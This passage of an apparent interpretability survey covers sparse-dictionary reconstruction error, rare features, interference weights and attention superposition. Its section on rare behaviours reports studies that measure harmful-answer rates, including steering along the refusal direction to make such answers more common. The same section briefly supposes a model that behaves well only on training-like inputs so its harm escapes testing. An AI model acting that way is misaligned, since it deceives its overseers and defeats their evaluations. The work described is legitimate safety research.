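The two-feature example from the section on superposition suggests why. Suppose a network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and a dictionary has learned only the first feature. Its reconstruction is ReLU(h), and its error is the second feature's contribution. If both features are rare, the best linear prediction from h explains only about half of that error. The other half would count as nonlinear, even though the only problem is a missing feature. In the two middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionaries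 grew and learned more features, which missing features alone would not easily explain. In four other layers, where the researchers had fewer dictionaries to compare, it fell somewhat.

### Differences between the two parts

To check whether the split is meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The dictionary trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A dictionary could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so the nonlinear error has at least some structure that sparse directions can capture.

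When the researchers put a reconstruction into Gemma and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear part may have mattered slightly more than its size would suggest. The nonlinear error is therefore not harmless noise, at least for average prediction loss.

### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

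A standard encoder computes all its latents in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a simple encoder of this kind cannot always find the best sparse code.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) draws on this 2024 result to argue that an encoder can leave an error even when the dictionary contains a combination of features that would reconstruct the activation more accurately. Some of the error that looks like a limit of sparse directions could therefore come from a weak encoder.

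Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

This is evidence against the encoder being the main source of nonlinear error, but the autoencoder could still cause that error through its dictionary. Absorption and hedging both produce wrong directions, which a better search cannot correct. The dictionary also learned its directions alongside the weak encoder. Dictionaries that Vompa trained together with matching pursuit damaged the model's predictions less than half as much as standard ones, though that experiment did not separate linear from nonlinear error.

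The other attempt used information from earlier in the network. The activation at layer 20 is the previous layer's activation plus the latest attention and multilayer perceptron outputs, and each of these has its own dictionary. Reconstructions from these dictionaries predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular, because the definition of nonlinear error includes that reconstruction. Even the more successful of the two attempts left most of the nonlinear error unexplained.

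### Dictionaries for a single subject

If absent features cause much of the error, a dictionary should do better when it has fewer features to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers. They compared these with the published general-purpose dictionaries at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models.

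The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance than general ones at every level of sparsity, and the models predicted text better with the medical dictionaries' reconstructions. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while example latents from a general dictionary were for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

The remaining error was harder to predict linearly, and the paper describes it as smaller but more purely nonlinear. This fits the account above, because specialising removes much of the error from absent features, so more of what remains is error that extra latents cannot fix. However, the paper also reports higher nonlinear error, measured as a share of the activations' variance. That would mean the nonlinear error grew in absolute terms, which is hard to reconcile with calling the remaining error smaller.

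O'Neill and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires, because a low error doesn't show that every feature is present. The subject they studied was also narrower than medicine, since about 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions.

The choice of text can also raise the error. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training text often have larger reconstruction errors and need more latents. A constant measured for a layer on one kind of text may therefore be different on another.

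### How far to trust the constant

The constant of 0.186 was extrapolated from dictionaries with at most about a million latents, and undertraining the largest ones could have inflated it. Zaher and colleagues report that the smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion. If the training needed grows with dictionary size as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the largest needed about 60 billion tokens, and those with 524,000 latents needed about 38 billion but received 8 billion.

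Another weakness of the floors that Zaher and colleagues fitted themselves is that the team first discarded 19 of 212 data points that broke the pattern their formula requires. Nine came from dictionaries whose error rose with size. The other ten failed a test that rejects implausible rates of improvement, including rates that increase as dictionaries grow. Accelerating improvement is evidence against a floor, so excluding it could favour finding one.

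Their results suggest that the constant varies by layer. Within each model, the fitted floor was higher where the activations were more curved and varied in more directions locally. Of the three layers they could fit in Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 had activations that varied locally in the most directions. The best-known estimate of the constant comes from layer 20, so it may reflect an unusually difficult layer.

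Gao and colleagues had suggested another cause, unstructured noise in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes their test, in which error on random noise fell with an exponent of only about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take over 30 million times as many latents, so the error would look constant over any range that researchers can test.

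### Small errors with large effects

Even an accurate measurement of the constant would be weak evidence of how much of the network's behaviour is missing, because reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance, and the network may depend heavily on a direction that varies little.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers found directions in a proprietary language model that strongly affect which words it will produce, immediately or later. They took vectors representing concepts and split each into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part held only about 6–7% of the variance, but replacing it with the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%. A dictionary could therefore explain over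 90% of the variance in such vectors and still miss most of what mattered for this task.

Dictionaries can also devote many latents to parts of the activations that barely affect the model's output. In another experiment that the survey describes, a standard dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one site, although changing that direction had no effect after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's outputs used two latents for it. Some of the error that standard dictionaries use many latents to reduce may therefore be irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

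### Measurements that would decide it

Larger dictionaries could test the constant if each is trained until its error stops falling. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve predicts that 16 million latents would leave 20% of the variance unexplained. A curve with no floor that matches the fitted curve at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents predicts about 17%. An error clearly below 18.6%, on the same text and with the same number of active latents, would show that the constant was too high. Training dictionaries of the existing sizes for longer would take less compute and could be tried first.

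If the constant remained, researchers would still need to find which part of the error it came from. Training better encoders and dictionaries together would show whether the autoencoder introduces it. Dense structure might also be easy to describe in another way. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small set of directions that can all be active at once. If these directions removed most of the constant, the obstacle would have been the sparsity requirement.

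The constant would be evidence of a wall if it persisted across these changes and across different kinds of method, and if the part of the activation behind it controlled important behaviour that the explained part could not account for. So far, researchers have shown that the missing part affects average prediction loss and that at least some explanations of specific behaviours depend on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed the dictionaries' errors in the residual stream, which severely disrupted a circuit built from dictionary latents. They did not isolate the effect of dense structure.

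## Are there too many rare features and behaviours to catalogue?

Larger dictionaries learn some features that smaller ones miss, but there may be far more features than any dictionary can hold. Olah argued this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024. A dictionary with 13 million features, trained on activations from Claude, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the full list is at least a hundred times longer than the dictionary, and the missing features are correspondingly rarer in text.

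The same reasoning applies to people. Claude could say who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. Networks may also have features that serve only to continue a memorised text. Olah thought dictionaries might never resolve these features. He noted that each would matter less because it is rare, and that a far more efficient kind of dictionary learning might still find them.

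### How common a concept must be

Two months earlier, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) measured how common a concept must be before a dictionary has a latent for it. They trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and gave the model short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". For each prompt they took the five most active latents, had Sonnet describe what each responds to, and asked a person whether any description was specifically about the concept. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

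The researchers then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In every category, whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having a latent if its name appeared slightly less than once per n tokens, where n is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

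By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. If each feature must also appear a fixed number of times in the training text, that text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so reaching features a hundred times rarer would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The dictionary would hold a hundred times as many features, so the average computation per feature would rise a hundredfold. Storage would also be a problem, because in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the encoder and decoder directions for a billion latents would contain about 8 trillion weights.

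The rule comes from dictionaries with roughly 1 million to 12 million live latents, so applying it to a billion is a long extrapolation. The count of live latents is also uncertain. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, so a working latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of being counted as dead.

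It is also unclear why the rare concepts were missing. The dictionaries were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so either the dictionaries had too few examples or Sonnet had learned these concepts less well. If the dictionaries had too few examples, researchers could add more text about London. The medical dictionaries in the previous section suggest that this helps, but researchers would need to know which subjects to add.

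Even when a concept has no latent of its own, the dictionary may still represent it through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. In principle, thirty independent yes-or-no features could distinguish a billion things. Olah's estimate counts things that Claude has information about, and some of them may be combinations of features already in the dictionary. But a researcher reading labels one at a time would not notice these combinations.

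Rare latents are also harder to check once found. In the same *Circuits Updates*, other Anthropic researchers tested how reliably four known latents activate when their concept is present. They had Claude search 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens, for relevant text. The search found too few examples to test the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one of the best known in the dictionary.

### How much activity the missing features carry

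Templeton and colleagues speculate that their threshold is related to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item occurs about 1/n times as often as the most frequent one. If features follow this law and a dictionary learns the most common ones first, a dictionary with n latents would learn features down to a frequency proportional to 1/n, which is roughly what they found.

Suppose that a network has a billion features that follow Zipf's law, and that a dictionary has found the commonest ten million. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n + 0.577, so the dictionary's features account for this share of all activations:

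(ln 10⁷ + 0.577)/(ln 10⁹ + 0.577) = 16.7/21.3 ≈ 0.78

The dictionary lacks 99% of the features, and these account for 22% of the activity. If 20 features are active on an average token, about four of them are missing from the dictionary. Each missing feature is very rare, but almost every token activates at least one.

This result depends heavily on how quickly frequencies fall. The table assumes that the nth feature's frequency is proportional to n^(−s), again with a billion features.

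| Exponent s | Activity carried by the 990 million missing features | Features needed to cover 99% of activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 70% | 960 million |
| 1 | 22% | 810 million |
| 1.1 | 8% | 490 million |
| 1.2 | 2% | 71 million |
| 1.5 | 0.02% | 5,800 |

With an exponent of 1.5, a dictionary could leave out nearly all the features and still describe nearly all the activity, but with 0.74 it would miss most of the activity. Templeton and colleagues' threshold fits an exponent of about 1. The 0.74 row uses the steeper of the two exponents from the section on curves. Those exponents describe dictionary latents and may not hold for the network's own features.

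Activity is also only a rough guide to importance. A feature for one coffee shop may determine the answer when somebody asks about that shop, but do nothing the rest of the time.

### Facts or mechanisms?

A billion missing features would matter less if they all worked in the same way. For example, if one mechanism retrieves the address of any shop from a table stored in the weights, researchers could describe that mechanism and look up entries when they need them, instead of reading a billion labels, which would take 32 years at one per second. Millions of unrelated rules, each affecting behaviour in its own way, would be a much bigger problem, because an explanation that left them out would fail wherever they apply.

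Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed something closer to the second picture in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their theory, networks acquire knowledge and skills in discrete units called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. Suppose the kth unit is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the first n units then has a remaining loss proportional to

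Σ_{k>n} k^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if they learn each unit abruptly. The researchers showed this on a toy task made of many separate problems. For language models, they grouped predictions that would change the weights in similar ways if trained on, and tentatively found that the sizes of the groups roughly followed the expected power law.

If the theory is right and each unit needs its own explanation, progress could be very slow. Halving the unexplained part takes 2^(1/α) times as many units, which is 4 times as many for α = 0.5 and about 1,000 times as many for α = 0.1. But a power law in the loss is weak evidence for a sequence of separate skills. The toy model of Liu, Liu and Gore, described in the section on superposition, produces a power law from interference between features, without any such sequence.

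Arithmetic is a useful test case because a short general method exists. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models seem to rely on many partial rules instead. Each neuron in a small set responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and favours the answers that fit that pattern. No single neuron works out the sum, but many of them favour the correct answer. Together, these rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

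Later studies found more orderly methods of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and appear to add them by combining rotations. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its last digit with something like a memorised addition table.

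These accounts may be partly compatible. Neurons that each respond to a range of numbers could each be covering part of a curve, as dictionary latents do. What looks like a bag of separate rules would then be a single mechanism seen one neuron at a time. But addition is an unusually orderly skill, and these studies cannot show how much of the rest of the tail can be described as compactly.

### Why averages hide rare behaviours

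Researchers usually judge dictionaries and explanations by their average accuracy on ordinary text. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in a hundred million, an explanation that omits this behaviour scores almost as well as one that includes it. Ordinary testing can miss the behaviour too. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a test of a million prompts would probably include none that trigger it, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred.

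Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that are rare in testing can also become common later, when people deliberately search for prompts that break a model. They also consider a model that behaves well only when its input resembles its training data. Such a model's harmful behaviour might almost never appear in tests.

Searching for bad prompts can reveal that a failure exists, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that it does not show how probable the failure is under a given distribution of prompts. An alternative is to estimate the total probability of a failure without listing every input or feature that leads to it. If that worked well enough, some safety questions could be answered without a full catalogue.

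### Estimating without finding every case

On average, it takes about 1/p random samples to see an event of probability p once. Wu and Hilton tested whether other methods could do better on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random sequences of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the top prediction. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with 4.3 billion samples. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

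The best methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs x from a distribution q in which the event is common, then corrected for the difference from the original distribution p:

P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, 0 if it does not]

To choose q, they followed the model's gradients towards inputs that favour the target token.

Another method, which did not involve searching for such inputs, split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

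Even so, methods of this kind may work where searching cannot. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The activation method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which researchers would not know in practice.

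Parulekar and Liu's own method works through a series of more likely events, much as nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, lead to a one-in-a-billion event. It had less bias than the earlier activation method, but its errors varied more between tokens. Some of the artificial activations it explores may also not correspond to any possible text. Like Wu and Hilton, they tested only models with up to four layers.

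In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with a calculation from the network's weights. Starting from a known distribution of inputs, they calculated the averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the activations, one layer at a time. They compared this with sampling on networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, their relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 600,000. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

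This is close to what interpretability would ideally provide, a prediction of rare behaviour from the network's workings. However, those networks were untrained and had random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that the structure created by training will need a different treatment, probably using information from the training process. Depth is also a difficulty, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers.

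### Rare failures in larger models

Researchers have had to specify a failure before estimating how often larger language models produce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

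An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many attempts its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of questions for another model, Olmo 3 7B. Unless it makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers, most of Llama's result is probably real.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common by steering the models along the refusal direction, then corrected for the change with importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A partial explanation can therefore help with rare behaviour, since the method required a direction that affects refusal but not a complete account of how refusal works. They also found that harmless-looking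 changes in wording could shift the probability for a question by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to others.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that extra training had made rare. In one example, a version of Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret passwords in a way that does not leak information through timing, but occasionally wrote an unsafe comparison. The method reverses the effect of the extra training on each token's probability:

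log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and larger values move past the base model, away from the tuned one. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers were unsafe. The researchers used the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolated back to the original models. Across all their tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated failure rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

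In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt in a small test produces a given harmful output, and used the highest values to predict the highest probability in a larger set. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶, the size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in rarity, which gives about 10^(−4.5) for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−3.4) for one in 100,000.

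In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. But they drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so they did not test whether the forecasts hold when users start asking different things.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail even without such a change. Using a small test of prompts from users' conversations that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability, across a larger set, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One explanation is that the larger set contains rare kinds of prompt that the small test lacks. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can succeed.

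To fix this, they trained the model itself so that its worst cases follow the forecast more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. So the predictability of rare behaviour depends partly on training, which developers control.

None of these estimates replaces a catalogue, because researchers must first decide which outcome to measure, whereas a complete list of features might reveal a behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

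### When a long tail becomes a wall

Rare features would form a practical wall if the resources needed to find one grew faster than its rarity, and if the undiscovered features controlled important behaviour. By the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured, the average resources needed per feature grow roughly in proportion to rarity. A full catalogue would already take a lot of resources at that rate, but the rate does not suggest a point beyond which rare features become disproportionately hard to find.

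Researchers could test this by training a model to respond distinctively to invented names that appear at known frequencies, from once per million tokens to once per billion. They could then record how large a dictionary and how much text they need to find the feature for each name. To test whether the missing features matter, they could look for rare behaviours that disappear when they remove the unexplained part of the activation, and that the known latents cannot reproduce.

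The case for a wall would be much weaker if a few shared mechanisms handled most rare features, or if researchers could put a limit on how much those missing from the catalogue can affect the output. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeking such limits with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to discard fine detail while tracking its effect at larger scales. The paper is a research agenda, and the limits have yet to be derived. To rule out a harmful response to one prompt in a hundred million, a limit would have to hold for that prompt as well as on average.

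## Can the computation be followed when features share weights?

A complete catalogue of features would describe what a network represents, but not how it computes one feature from others. Suppose a latent activates whenever a closing bracket is due. The network might count the open brackets or recognise a few common patterns in code, and the latent's activations on ordinary text could be the same in both cases. To find out which method the network uses, a researcher has to trace the connections from earlier features to the latent. Those connections pass through layers with fewer dimensions than features, so packing features together distorts the connections too.

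### How packing creates connections

As in the section on superposition, let the activation h be a sum of feature directions w_j with strengths f_j. Suppose a later layer computes a new feature g_i by reading the activation along a direction v_i, adding an offset b_i and applying a ReLU. Then

g_i = ReLU(v_i·h + b_i) = ReLU(Σ_j (v_i·w_j) f_j + b_i)

The number v_i·w_j acts as a weight from feature j to feature i. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it. They compute it by multiplying together the weights between the two features.

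For example, suppose a network stores "this token is a comma" along (1, 0) and "this token is a digit" along (0.6, 0.8). A later feature, "a new clause is starting", reads along (1, 0) with an offset of −0.8. Multiplying out gives

clause = ReLU(comma + 0.6 × digit − 0.8)

A comma at strength 1 activates the clause feature at 0.2. A digit at strength 1 gives −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. No token is both a comma and a digit, so deleting the 0.6 weight on digits would never change the result. But someone reading the weights might conclude that digits matter more than half as much as commas for detecting clauses.

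The 0.6 is an interference weight, a connection that exists only because features are packed together and is either irrelevant or harmful to what the network does. Such weights are hard to avoid because the network cannot set each virtual weight separately. A million features in one layer and a million in a later one have a trillion virtual weights between them, but in 4,096 dimensions it takes only about 8 billion numbers to specify all two million directions.

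### Telling real weights from interference

Olah listed interference weights as one of five hurdles in Anthropic's July 2024 update. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggested that these weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one prompt. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

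In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to copy 100 sparse features through 20 dimensions. Copying needs only a connection from each feature to itself, so any virtual weight between different features is interference. Two networks trained from different random seeds both had clearly positive copying weights, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In that example, discarding small weights would remove most of the interference, but this is harder in real models. The base64 latent that Anthropic found in a one-layer language model in 2023 seems to have real and interfering weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, which packs 128 features into 16 dimensions.

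The researchers discuss two more principled definitions. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would have without packing, and the other measures how the loss changes when the weight is removed. Either would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target, looked more promising when the researchers measured how much of the total benefit these substitutes kept than when they counted how many useful weights the substitutes found.

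In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the effect on loss in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To get readable units, they described its multilayer perceptron with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the perceptron's output from its input. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents, attention heads and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

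This model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects. The example is convincing because it uses tokens and outputs, which are known units, rather than features from a dictionary, so the odd connection can't be the result of a badly chosen feature.

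Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance is weighted by the model's probabilities p, so a large contribution to a token with almost no probability hardly counts. The weight to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN", while the weight to "E" ranked second.

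Effectiveness takes much less compute to measure than helpfulness, and in a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. Harmful weights appeared only lower in the effectiveness ranking. A weight's size is a less reliable guide, though it sometimes works. For one latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also the useful ones.

Sorting weights by effectiveness can make a computation easier to follow. One latent activates on line breaks in repetitive code. Its largest incoming weights come from a token's position in the text, but position has little net effect on it, because a second path, through attention, carries nearly the opposite position signal and the two add up to a roughly constant amount. The most effective weights explain the latent better. They show that attention signals whether the text is the right kind of code, and that direct connections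 from other whitespace tokens keep the latent from activating on those tokens.

This did not make the whole model simple. The table shows the loss, in nats, when the researchers kept only the most effective weights. The full model's training loss was about 3.3 nats.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
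| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Even in the last row, about 17 times as many connections remain as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the connections, roughly the original number of parameters, badly damaged performance. A better score for each weight would not help much, because almost half of the weights in a larger sample were helpful on average. However, about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. This estimate adds up effects measured one weight at a time and ignores how they interact.

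Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the units they used. The same model can have dense connections between one set of units and sparse connections between another, and some of their transcoder's latents still had several meanings. More training might also have shrunk some of the model's harmful weights, since its loss was still falling when training stopped.

Discarding interference weights is also risky because both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss weights that matter only on rare prompts. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore these weights when checking a model's alignment, but aren't fully convinced.

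### Behaviours spread over attention heads

An attention head has a pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and a matrix, which sets what information the head copies. The repeated-text circuit at the start of the report could be described one head at a time. But in attention superposition, a network spreads one behaviour over several heads, and each head takes part in several behaviours.

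Suppose one head splits its attention equally between a person's title and a date, and a second head splits its attention equally between the date and a token that carries no information. If the second head copies the same information as the first but with the opposite sign, the dates cancel and the two heads together copy only the title. Looking at either head's attention pattern alone would not reveal this. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained two-head model that uses interference between the heads to solve a task perfectly.

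Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for the same thing in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature could move information using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. A version that tied each feature to a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

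If each behaviour belonged to one head, the restriction should have done little harm. But the restricted version may also be harder to train, and the researchers call the result only a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. Many features in the unrestricted version had clear meanings, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

That method copies its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain why the model attends where it does. This can be the most important part of the computation. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, the reasoning lies in how it selects that option.

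The attention score between two tokens is a product of their activations, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i f′_j (w_i·A w_j)

The matrix A belongs to the head, and f and f′ are the feature strengths at the two tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through such interactions and adding them to attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached one output on one prompt. Explaining the head's behavior in general is harder, because the terms w_i·A w_j are virtual weights too, and Turner and colleagues found the same mixture of helpful, harmful and ineffective connections among them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) took a more exploratory approach, with an interactive tool for inspecting heads across a wide range of text.

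### Computing needs more room than storing

Theoretical results give some idea of how much sharing to expect. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute pairwise ANDs, features that are active only when two given inputs both are. In one task, the network computes the ANDs for an ordered list of d′ input pairs. If few outputs are active at a time, storing which ones are active takes a width of order log d′, but computing them takes a far larger width.

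The proof counts possible tasks. The same d′ pairs can appear in d′! different orders, and a network needs different parameters for each order. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(d′!) bits, which grows like d′ log d′. A fixed number of layers of width m has on the order of m² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order

√(d′ log d′)

Increasing the outputs from 1 million to 100 million raises the storage requirement by a third but makes the width needed for computation about 12 times as large. A version of the bound holds even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a specified set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network whose width, of order √d′ log d′, comes close to the bound when at most two inputs are active.

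Under these assumptions, a layer can compute only about as many features as it has parameters, far fewer than it can store. This limit on computation doesn't limit what researchers can understand, and it might even help them.

However, the bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute every task in the family, given suitable parameters. A network that computes only one list can be much smaller, especially if the list follows a pattern. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied the most regular list, which contains every possible pair, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024).

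Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset S of the inputs, with a weight of 1 and an offset of −1:

y = ReLU(Σ_{i in S} x_i − 1)

The inputs are 0 or 1, so each neuron activates only if at least two of its inputs are 1. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, three of them active, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given input with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are connected to both inputs in any given pair. Their average output is about 1.1 if both inputs are active, 0.2 if only one is, and 0.03 if neither is. Checking whether this average exceeds 0.5 almost always shows correctly whether both are active, so the 10,000 neurons compute the AND of each of the 499,500 pairs. Every neuron contributes to thousands of these ANDs, and labelling neurons one at a time would not reveal how the layer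 works.

Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to inputs that are themselves in superposition. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND linearly readable, so a successful probe for "French and a question" is weak evidence that training built a circuit for that combination, or that later layers use it.

Neither set of results shows what a particular trained network does. Both concern yes-or-no features with few active at once, and both use constructions whose weights the researchers chose. The guarantees can also require extremely wide layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that one of Hänni and colleagues' widths contains a factor of log⁸ d, which in base 2 is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

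### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Researchers have studied what training produces in small networks with too few neurons for their task. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time. With one neuron per function, the network could compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The average squared error on an ignored function is 1/6 when its input is active, so this naive solution averages 1/12 across all 100 functions. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because the functions shared neurons.

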